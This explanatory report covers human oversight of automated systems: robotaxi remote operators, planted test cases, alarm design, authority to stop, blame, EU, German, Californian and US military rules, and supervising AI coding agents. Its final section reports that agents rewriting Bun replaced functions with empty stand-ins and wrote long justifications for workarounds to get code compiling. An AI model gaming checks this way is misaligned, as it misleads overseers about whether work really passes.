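*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of various kinds of adaptive automation. Adaptive automation improved performance on safety-related measures, such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). An average person with adaptive automation would therefore do better than about 62% of people without it. Few of the studies could measure accidents directly.

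Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when a drop in the operator's performance triggered the change, which some people experienced as a reprimand. Triggers based on the operator's state, such as her workload, worked best. Switching can also leave her unsure who is in control, so the display should show clearly who is, and she should be able to reverse the change quickly.

A company should not try to keep a driver alert by handing her control without warning at 45 mph, because drivers can take more than half a minute to steady their steering. It can instead schedule manual driving on a quiet road, or ask a remote operator to plan a stopped car's route herself. It should also check whether the driver or operator is still attentive an hour later.

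### Planting test cases

Airport screeners, like people who supervise reliable machines, watch for something that rarely happens, because very few bags contain a weapon. People miss a larger share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target.

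Many airports use software that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener reports one of these images, she learns immediately that it was a test, and the software records her score. American screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

The tests may also improve detection directly, by making targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a set of four experiments published in 2026, reports that scattered test targets helped people find rare real ones. The experiments also examined whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the tests, which matters for a robotaxi company because it can plant only the failures it has thought of.

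Another difficulty is that planted images can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of planted images, and 24% contained visible artifacts. A screener who learns to spot the artifacts may score well without getting any better at finding bombs.

A robotaxi company could mix live requests with recorded ones in which the software suggests a dangerous answer. Suppose an operator answers 200 requests a shift and the software suggests a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. She would see a real dangerous suggestion about once every 50 shifts. Adding two recorded ones to each shift would take up about 1% of her work and make dangerous suggestions about a hundred times as common.

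After 20 shifts, an operator would have seen 40 planted cases. If she caught 36, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. That would be precise enough to identify someone who misses half the cases, but not to rank two good operators fairly.

Operators should know that the company plants test cases, but not when. The software must keep their answers to these cases from reaching live cars. It should tell operators that a case was a test only after they have answered it, so that nobody dismisses a real emergency as a drill. Live requests should come first whenever the queue is long.

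### Alarms and handovers

An alarm helps only if it leaves the operator enough time to act. In the Tempe crash, the operator had 0.2 seconds but would have needed at least a couple of seconds. In such cases the machine has to act by itself. Testing can show in advance which alarms will regularly come too late.

When several useful alarms arrive together, the operator should first see the one that leaves her the least time to spare and has the most serious consequences. For example, one alarm might report that a passenger has lost some earphones, another that a car is blocking an ambulance that is a minute away, and a third that a truck has parked safely on the shoulder. A queue in order of arrival might put the earphones ahead of the ambulance.

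The display should reserve its most striking signal for the most urgent problem. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experimental air traffic control display that highlighted any aircraft calling the controller and used a special animation to warn of a possible collision. There is little direct evidence on how to rank alarms from a whole fleet, so a company would have to test its ranking in a simulator with overloaded operators.

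Researchers have studied shift handovers more in hospitals than in remote operations. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a handover program in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors learned to cover the severity of each patient's illness, a summary, outstanding tasks and what might go wrong. The person taking over repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

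The same structure would suit a control room. The outgoing operator could name any vehicle in difficulty, the streets she has closed and what she expects next, and her colleague would repeat these back. An operator handling an incident should normally finish it before handing over. Staggered shift changes would prevent half the room from being new to the situation at once.

### Work that people can care about

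Breaks and alarms do little to help an operator who thinks her work is pointless. Work design is the study of how a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect the people who do it. In one model, called SMART, good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, applied this model to oversight. They held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

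Most participants started to regrade everything. They knew this was inefficient, but the page looked like the tests they used to grade, and some felt responsible for any error. They described feeling bored, frustrated and useless. One participant, who looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, had a better experience than the rest.

The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They added filters for borderline cases, and two groups removed the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to check every grade. Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve design considerations, including variety of skills, feedback on the effect of interventions, choice of method and contact with colleagues. They did not test whether any of these helps people catch more errors.

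*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of a real oversight job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, yet they found the job tedious, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The conversations were repetitive, and the tutors had little contact with the students they were meant to help. They also could not see whether their comments changed anything. For most of the course the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them.

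In week 9 the researchers made six changes.

| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued it highly because they could pick more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own reviews | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
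| A way to save conversations for later | Little needed, though one tutor used it to keep cases for discussion with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed direct corrections, but students were anonymous and could not reply |

Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor. Ratings of connection with others did not rise, even though tutors praised the sharing page, perhaps because the page made them notice what was missing. The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks and received all the changes at once. The researchers asked about the quality of the work but did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

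After the redesign, tutors still doubted that their comments mattered and still disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same behavior to be a fault in one chat and correct in another. A better screen can make such disagreements visible, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error.

A robotaxi company could act on both points cheaply. It could write down what counts as a good answer to each type of request. If an operator reports that cars misjudge a certain junction, it could tell her whether the engineers agreed and when they fixed the problem.

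### Who may stop the system?

An operator who cares about the job and sees a danger still needs the authority to act. The Tempe operator could brake without asking anyone, but a remote operator may want to stop a car, close a street or suspend service across a city. These actions affect very different numbers of people, so the authority required for each should differ. The table shows one workable arrangement.

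| Action | Who can start it without permission | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one stopped vehicle | Any operator | She logs the reason |
| Close a street to the fleet | Any operator | A supervisor reviews it within minutes, and it stands until then |
| Suspend service in a city | The shift supervisor | A senior manager reviews it, and it stands until then |
| Restart after any of these | Nobody alone | A second person confirms that the reason has gone |

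Stopping needs less permission than restarting because a mistaken stop usually does less harm. But some stops create danger, such as a car halted in front of a fire station, so operators also need authority to move vehicles out of the way. If an operator needs a superior's decision, the escalation route should name a person on duty and a deputy, and set a time limit after which the safer action goes ahead. Similarly, a worker on Toyota's assembly lines who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops at a set point unless the leader resolves the problem first.

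After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report a problem and request that testing stop. This is useful for problems that develop over days, but it is too slow for an emergency because someone else has to grant the request.

Formal authority also means little if using it damages an operator's prospects. Someone who weighs the costs should stop the system when

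chance of real danger > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of missing a danger)

Suppose a needless stop costs the company $200 and a missed danger costs it $1 million on average. It should want its operators to stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.02%. The operator faces different costs. A needless stop might cost her $50 in lost bonus, and a missed danger an average of $5,000, since most missed dangers cause no crash and nobody finds out about them. Her own interests favor stopping only when the chance exceeds about 1%, a threshold fifty times as high. (All these figures are illustrative.)

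The company can close this gap by protecting people who stop the system in good faith. If a needless stop costs the operator $1 instead of $50, her threshold for stopping the system falls to the company's. To get the same result through punishment alone, the company would have to raise her average cost of missing a danger from $5,000 to $250,000.

A company that protects operators from discipline for mistaken stops should still be able to study those stops. An operator who makes many more of them than her colleagues may need training, and if everyone stops at the same junction, the software may need work. A month before the Tempe crash, Uber reminded supervisors that operators who felt too tired to drive could go home without being disciplined. A similar written promise could cover stops, as long as the operators themselves receive it.

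Commercial pressure often reaches operators indirectly. Scoring operators on how quickly they clear requests, as Waymo does in part, can discourage them from stopping even if no one forbids it. Uber's move to one operator per car put more cars on the road, but it also removed the person most likely to object if the operator used a phone. Managers who are responsible for the number of rides or test miles should therefore not have the final say on whether to suspend operations. Uber later moved its operational safety and training teams out of the operations department, which gave them some independence from such managers.

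### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators often serve as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator takes the blame for an accident, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) raises a related objection to turning active controllers into passive monitors while society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

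The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits Elish's description. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She had not chosen to work alone, disable the Volvo's brakes or delay the alert, but the failure was partly within her control because she chose to watch a show.

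The usual reply to Elish, which has some experimental support, is that people are more careful when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Skitka's earlier work, the students who made the most errors tended to feel that the automated aid had relieved them of responsibility. An operator who believes that nobody is responsible may reasonably see no need to monitor the system.

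Responsibility can also make people careful in unhelpful ways. Some graders in the 2025 workshops felt so responsible for the AI's errors that they tried to redo all its work, and were willing to work weekends to do it. Fear of blame may also lead operators to hide near misses, which the company needs to know about to improve the job.

Holding operators accountable can improve only what they can change. An operator can reasonably be held responsible for keeping her phone in her bag and for reporting that she is too tired to continue, but not for failing to react to an alarm that gives her a fifth of a second. If naming a responsible person makes people careful, the company should also name the managers who decide how many people sit in each car, when the alarm sounds and who checks the video. In 2018, nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the full-time job of assessing the risks of such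 decisions.

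## What do laws and military rules require of organizations?

No law stopped Uber from putting one person in each test car instead of two. Most of the rules on who may supervise an autonomous system and what that person must know came later. Germany has had an ordinance on driverless vehicles since 2022, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California adopted a large package of rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

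| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Germany, driverless vehicles | California, remote assistants | US military, 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | People with the "necessary" competence and authority | An engineer or certified technician; assistants need three years' relevant work | Anyone with a valid driver's license and the right certificate | Trained operators |
| First training | Left to the employer | From the vehicle's manufacturer | On the system, the tools and escalation, with a test | On the weapon's capabilities and limits |
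| Retraining | No interval | At least yearly for assistants, with a practical exam | No interval | Periodic review of the training itself |
| Staffing or response time | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match | None | Staff must answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | None |
| Power to intervene | Override an output or stop the system | Deactivate the driving function, approve maneuvers | Immobilize the vehicle | Activate and deactivate the system |
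| Maximum systems per person | None | None | None | None |

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds and runs its own system is both. (Confusingly, the Act uses "operator" for companies of either kind, and not for the person at the desk.)

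The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as grading exams, screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies do not have to follow the oversight rules yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in the National Law Review, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

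Even then, the oversight rules will not directly cover robotaxis, drones, ships or weapons. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. For products under certain older safety laws, including those on motor vehicles, drones and marine equipment, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and these do not include the articles on oversight.

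The EU amended those older laws instead. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under them, it must take account of the AI Act's design requirements, which include designing for human oversight. The duty to assign competent people doesn't carry over because it is in a different part of the Act. A robotaxi company in Europe may therefore have to build a car that people can oversee, but any duty to employ people able to oversee it has to come from other law, such as Germany's ordinance.

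The Act's oversight rules will matter most for software used to evaluate people. A university that used an AI system to grade exams, as in Faas and colleagues' workshops, would be the deployer of a high-risk system.

### Systems that people can oversee, and people to do it

The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of July 2026. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

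- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

Most of this fits the evidence on what operators need. The qualification about a safe state is important because stopping can cause harm. Less evidence supports the item on automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, briefing people on the bias helped only partly, and a label with an instruction to verify did not help. A provider could probably satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, which is about the least effective option.

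Article 14 specifies a number of staff only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, so the waiver can cover some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

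The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 16% of them. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and follows it, the figure stays at 40%. Skitka's pairs, who worked together, showed as much automation bias as people working alone.

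The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

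Including authority is a strength, but the article doesn't define "necessary" and explicitly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. Faas's participants could overrule the AI system but had less than 15 seconds for each answer. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but an employer who reads the article today can't tell how much time that would be.

Technical standards may eventually supply some of this detail. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Delays to the standards were a main reason for postponing the rules.

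### A softer duty to teach staff about AI

One training duty already applies, and it covers many AI systems that are not on the high-risk list. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognize its risks.

The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty. The old wording required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new wording requires measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Suppose a company gives ten employees an hour's course and three fail the quiz. Previously, a regulator could have questioned whether the staff's literacy was sufficient. The company can now reply that it supported the development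 of their literacy, which is all the law requires.

The practical change may be modest, because "to their best extent" already allowed for some failures. Companies must still take account of each person's knowledge and the setting in which they will use the system. The Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives. Organizations that deploy high-risk systems will also come under the stricter wording of Article 26 once it applies. They will then find it hard to argue that someone who failed the course has the necessary competence.

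### Germany wants an engineer

German law requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the driving function and approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which the legislature last amended in May 2026, has unusually specific requirements for this person. She must have:

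- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driver's license of the class that the vehicle would need
- a clean enough record, with no more than three penalty points for traffic offenses

She may use assistants if the vehicle's keeper (normally the company that runs it) consents. They don't need an engineering qualification, but they must have worked for at least three years in transport or with motor vehicles. The manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any significant changes to it. Each course ends with a practical exam in which they deal with simulated malfunctions. They need a driver's license valid for the vehicle if they approve maneuvers or drive it by hand.

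The yearly exam is the most useful of these requirements because it is the only one that tests how an assistant responds when something goes wrong. In the Berlin experiments, people who had experienced failures in training were much better at catching the first silent fault. But the ordinance doesn't specify which malfunctions the exam must include, so an assistant could pass by responding to loud alarms without ever having to find a fault the vehicle hasn't reported. A year is also a long gap between exams when the software may change every month.

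Oddly, the ordinance requires the supervisor to have completed the manufacturer's training only once and sets no interval for retraining her. Her engineering degree doesn't cover changes made in later software releases, such as a change last month in how the car behaves near school buses, though the drafters may have assumed that an engineer would keep up with the technology. An engineering education probably helps with understanding sensors and failure modes, but there is very little evidence on whether engineers answer remote requests better than experienced taxi drivers. This would be fairly easy to test.

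The ordinance also regulates restarts. When a vehicle has put itself into its safest available state, typically a stop, the supervisor must investigate why before letting it continue, and must document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company must remove it immediately and investigate afterward using the stored data.

Investigating stopped vehicles could be slow in a surge. For illustration, if 800 vehicles stopped at once and each investigation took five minutes, ten people would need six hours and forty minutes to finish.

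The ordinance requires the vehicle keeper to provide suitable rooms and computer systems for the supervisor and to report personnel changes without delay. If the staff no longer meet the requirements, or nobody can reliably deactivate the vehicles, the authority must revoke the permit for the area where the vehicles operate. The ordinance does not limit how many vehicles or assistants one supervisor may have.

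### California certifies people for each kind of request

In California, a remote assistant needs only a valid driver's license. The state puts much more emphasis on what the company has trained the assistant to do. The requirements for test vehicles are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

A company may assign a request only to someone it has certified for that type of request. That person must first complete basic training on the driving system, the tools and when to escalate a problem, and then any further training the type requires. The company must test the person's readiness for each type and keep a current list of who may answer which types of request. The person must be able to immobilize the vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

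Certifying people by task makes more sense than requiring the same credential for everything, since checking a cabin for litter and planning a route around a fire are very different jobs. The weakness is that the company designs the course, sets the exam and marks it, while the DMV receives a course outline. The requirements for assistants set no pass mark or date for retraining.

Remote drivers face stricter rules than remote assistants. They need a state permit and three years with a license, and their employers must explain how they will prevent fatigue. Employers of remote assistants don't have to explain this. The California State Assembly notes that limits on working hours apply only to remote drivers of heavy vehicles, who may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour period. California taxi drivers may drive for up to 12 hours a day. A company could legally give a remote assistant a longer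 shift than either limit allows, even though a remote assistant's advice can send a car past a stopped school bus, as happened in Austin.

On staffing, the company must describe how it decides how many assistants should be available. It can choose any method it likes.

The rules on emergencies are much firmer. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and have someone answer it within 30 seconds. That person must have situational awareness of the vehicle, so a general call center would not meet the requirement. Officials beside a car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through the car. When officials declare an area off-limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

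A few people might have been enough to meet this standard during the San Francisco blackout. Dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If calls arrived at random and each took five minutes of someone's attention, standard queueing formulas predict that about 9% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds with two people answering, and about 1% with three. But these people would need to have no other work, and emergency calls tend to bunch together, so a careful company would assign more.

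The rule's 30-second limit covers only answering the call, and getting the car moved may still take twenty minutes. The person answering also can't easily have situational awareness of one car among thousands before knowing which car the call is about. In practice she will have to build that awareness during the call, so the software needs to bring up the right car quickly.

The California DMV can now enforce its autonomous vehicle rules more flexibly. Previously, its only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a company's permit, and it seldom did either. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can now restrict the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather the fleet operates. A regulator is probably more likely to use a sanction that does not shut the company down.

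Companies must also report each month on vehicles that get stuck in a traffic lane, including how long each one was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency crew. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. Most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would not be reported, because more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. A stop would also go unreported if the car drove on after a remote assistant gave it advice, even if it had blocked an ambulance for ten minutes.

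### What seven companies told a senator

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked, among other things, how often their operators step in, and all seven declined to tell him. Their reasons varied:

- Interiano, writing for Aurora, replied that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing on sensitive matters.
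- May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly to be informative, and that figures from different companies would mislead because nobody has standardized them.
- Waymo considered the raw number irrelevant to its software's performance, since its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. It added that the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing.
- Nuro cited security and privacy as well as confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets.
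- Zoox described how its operators work without addressing the frequency.

Motional gave a partial answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. These shares don't show whether the cars need less help overall. For example, if Motional had 1,000 interactions in 2022, about 900 would have involved obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same, the total would now be about 106. If the total stayed at 1,000, the other kinds would have risen from 100 to 940.

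May Mobility has a point about comparability, since one company might count every request its software sends and another only those that a person answers. A regulator could fix this by defining what counts as a request. Commercial secrecy is a better argument against publishing the number than against giving it to a regulator in confidence. Waymo objected in its letter partly because Markey's office could not offer legal protection for the number.

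Markey also asked whether remote assistance had ever contributed to a crash or near miss. Motional said it had not. Waymo treated such details as confidential in its letter, and May Mobility referred him to its federal crash reports.

The companies disclosed more about latency, the time information takes to travel between vehicle and operator. The figures in this table come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

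| Company | Typical one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Each company is setting its own safety threshold, as Markey's office concluded, because no federal rule sets one. Whether the differences are dangerous depends on the task. A half-second delay would be alarming if someone were remotely steering a car at 30 mph, which travels 22 feet in that time, but it hardly matters if the car has already stopped to wait for advice. Zoox added that its cars would not act on stale advice that conflicted with what they could detect, though the Austin incident shows that a car's own checks don't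 catch every mistake.

The office also criticized Waymo because about half its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. California's DMV has confirmed that a foreign license is valid for this work. Waymo replied that its agents in the Philippines learn American road rules, take drug tests and leave the most complex emergencies to colleagues in the United States.

The criticism has some merit. The United States has laws about stopped school buses that a driving test elsewhere may not cover. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was working in Michigan, so that case is not evidence against the overseas staff. A strict license rule would also exclude people like the few remote operators at Motional who could not get a license because of a physical disability, which may not affect their work at a screen. Testing all agents on the local rules relevant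 to the requests they handle would address the concern more directly.

Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for operators' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. The public would probably learn the most from the reporting requirement.

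California's DMV will see some of the information that the companies withheld from Markey. Before testing driverless vehicles, a company must give the DMV a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough. It must include response times for remote assistance, average and maximum delays, and an explanation of how the information on the operator's screen supports her situational awareness.

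Without federal rules, companies have partly regulated themselves. An industry consortium published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, and Aurora reports that it conforms to it. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its program against the best practice, which included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centers. Waymo also retrains its agents every six months, twice as often as Germany requires for assistants. NHTSA did impose training and reporting requirements for remote assistance on one company, Zoox, as part of an exemption to demonstrate its purpose-built robotaxi.

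### What military rules ask for

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some less autonomous ones. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the appropriate level can differ with the weapon and the situation.

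Several of its requirements concern the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop the attack or get further input from the operator.

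Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. At the second review, they check that adequate training and procedures exist, that the service reviews them periodically, and that operators and commanders use them to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. These requirements describe what an operator needs better than most civilian rules do.

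The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases or ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. This seems to cover Patriot in its usual role. The exemption is reasonable because such weapons are long established and their crews have very little time to act. But the best-documented friendly-fire failures of an automated weapon involved this kind of system, and the services still have to train its crews properly without that outside check.

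The Patriot crews of 2003 would have met a rule that required only "trained" operators, even though they did not understand when the system would be wrong.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closer to that problem. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. Under it, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, including commanders. These people should understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. States should also be able to detect unintended behavior and deactivate the system. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so its effect depends on what each country writes into its own training.

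United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. A group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2023 the group agreed in a report that states should, where necessary, limit the targets an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. Drafts the group discussed in 2025 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

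Limits on time and area make a weapon's effects easier to predict, which helps the operator in a way that training can't. Suppose, for illustration, that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours. If a weapon is active there for ten minutes, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is about 8%. Over ten hours, it is more than 99%. A commander who has checked the area can reasonably rely on that check for the ten-minute period. If the weapon is active for ten hours, the check will almost certainly be out of date before it switches off, however well she understands its software.

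### What the rules leave to the employer

Lawmakers have found credentials easiest to regulate because an inspector can quickly check whether a company's staff have the required degree, license or course certificate. Credentials exclude some unsuitable people, but they are weaker evidence that someone will notice and understand a rare failure. Casner and colleagues tested Boeing 747 pilots with impeccable credentials, and nearly all of them made significant errors without the flight computer.

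The rules leave workload almost entirely to the employer. None of those in the table sets a maximum number of systems per person, and the limit of about three vehicles per operator that Chinese regulators long applied has since been relaxed. There is a reasonable case against such a limit, because fan-out varies with the software and a cap of 20 could be too high for one company and needlessly low for another. A fixed number could also become obsolete quickly. California adopted its final rules 20 months after publishing the first draft in August 2024, while the behavior of Waymo's software around school buses changed twice in three months.

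That argument doesn't justify having no rule. A regulator can specify the result and let the company work out the staffing, as California has done for emergency calls. It could do the same for requests from the vehicles, for example by requiring companies to answer nearly all of them within a set time, even on the worst day they can reasonably expect. A company with better software would then need fewer people, as it should. The standard would also have to cover the accuracy of the answers, or companies could meet it by rushing their operators.

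The other large gap is proof that operators are competent. The EU will require competence but doesn't define a test for it. California requires a test but lets the company write and mark it. Germany's exam with simulated malfunctions comes closest to providing proof, but the manufacturer runs the course and has an interest in seeing people pass. Airline pilots must satisfy an examiner approved by the aviation authority. A similar arrangement for remote operators could be simple. An outside examiner could choose a few faults from the company's incident records, without telling anyone which, and watch how the operators respond.

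## What changes when the system is an AI agent doing office or software work?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Someone who supervises one in an office usually needs no license or exam, and often nobody has assigned her the job. She has to check the agent's work because she asked for it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, but use is spreading to other work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The share of sessions spent on writing documents or analyzing data roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, from about 10% to 20%.

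The operator of an agent still has to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act, with the same limited attention as anyone else. A remote operator can see at a glance that a car is on the wrong side of the road, but an agent's operator has to read a contract summary to notice that it omits a clause, and the agent writes faster than she reads. A single request may involve a database, a spreadsheet and an email, each of which can go wrong in a different way. She also wants the result and has other work to do. The model behind the agent may change every few weeks with no visible change on her screen.

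Agents are easier to supervise in one respect, because the operator may have hours to respond instead of seconds. Leaving a report half-finished doesn't usually put anyone in danger, and engineers can keep an agent's code in a separate copy until someone approves it. But an agent can pay an invoice or delete records before anyone can intervene, so actions with immediate effects need a check beforehand.

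### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) shows how much work one person may now have to oversee. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code, and memory-management mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude agents translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

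Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour (an illustrative figure). She would need about 1,340 hours to read 535,496 lines, or 122 hours a day for 11 days. At the peak, around 64 agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so she would need more than three hours to read one minute's output.

Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he relied mainly on other checks. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code only to find faults. The agents then got the code to compile, then to run simple commands, and finally to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running before he accepted the new code, and he did not release it to ordinary users immediately.

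When Sumner found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the line of code. For example, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain, and the problem stopped within hours. He was exercising supervisory control over the whole process and paid very little attention to any single agent.

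By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions that the checks missed, meaning features that broke in the translation. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a type of check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the developers' version worked but the released one did not. Tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for, and reviewers built on the same model as the agents may miss the same errors.

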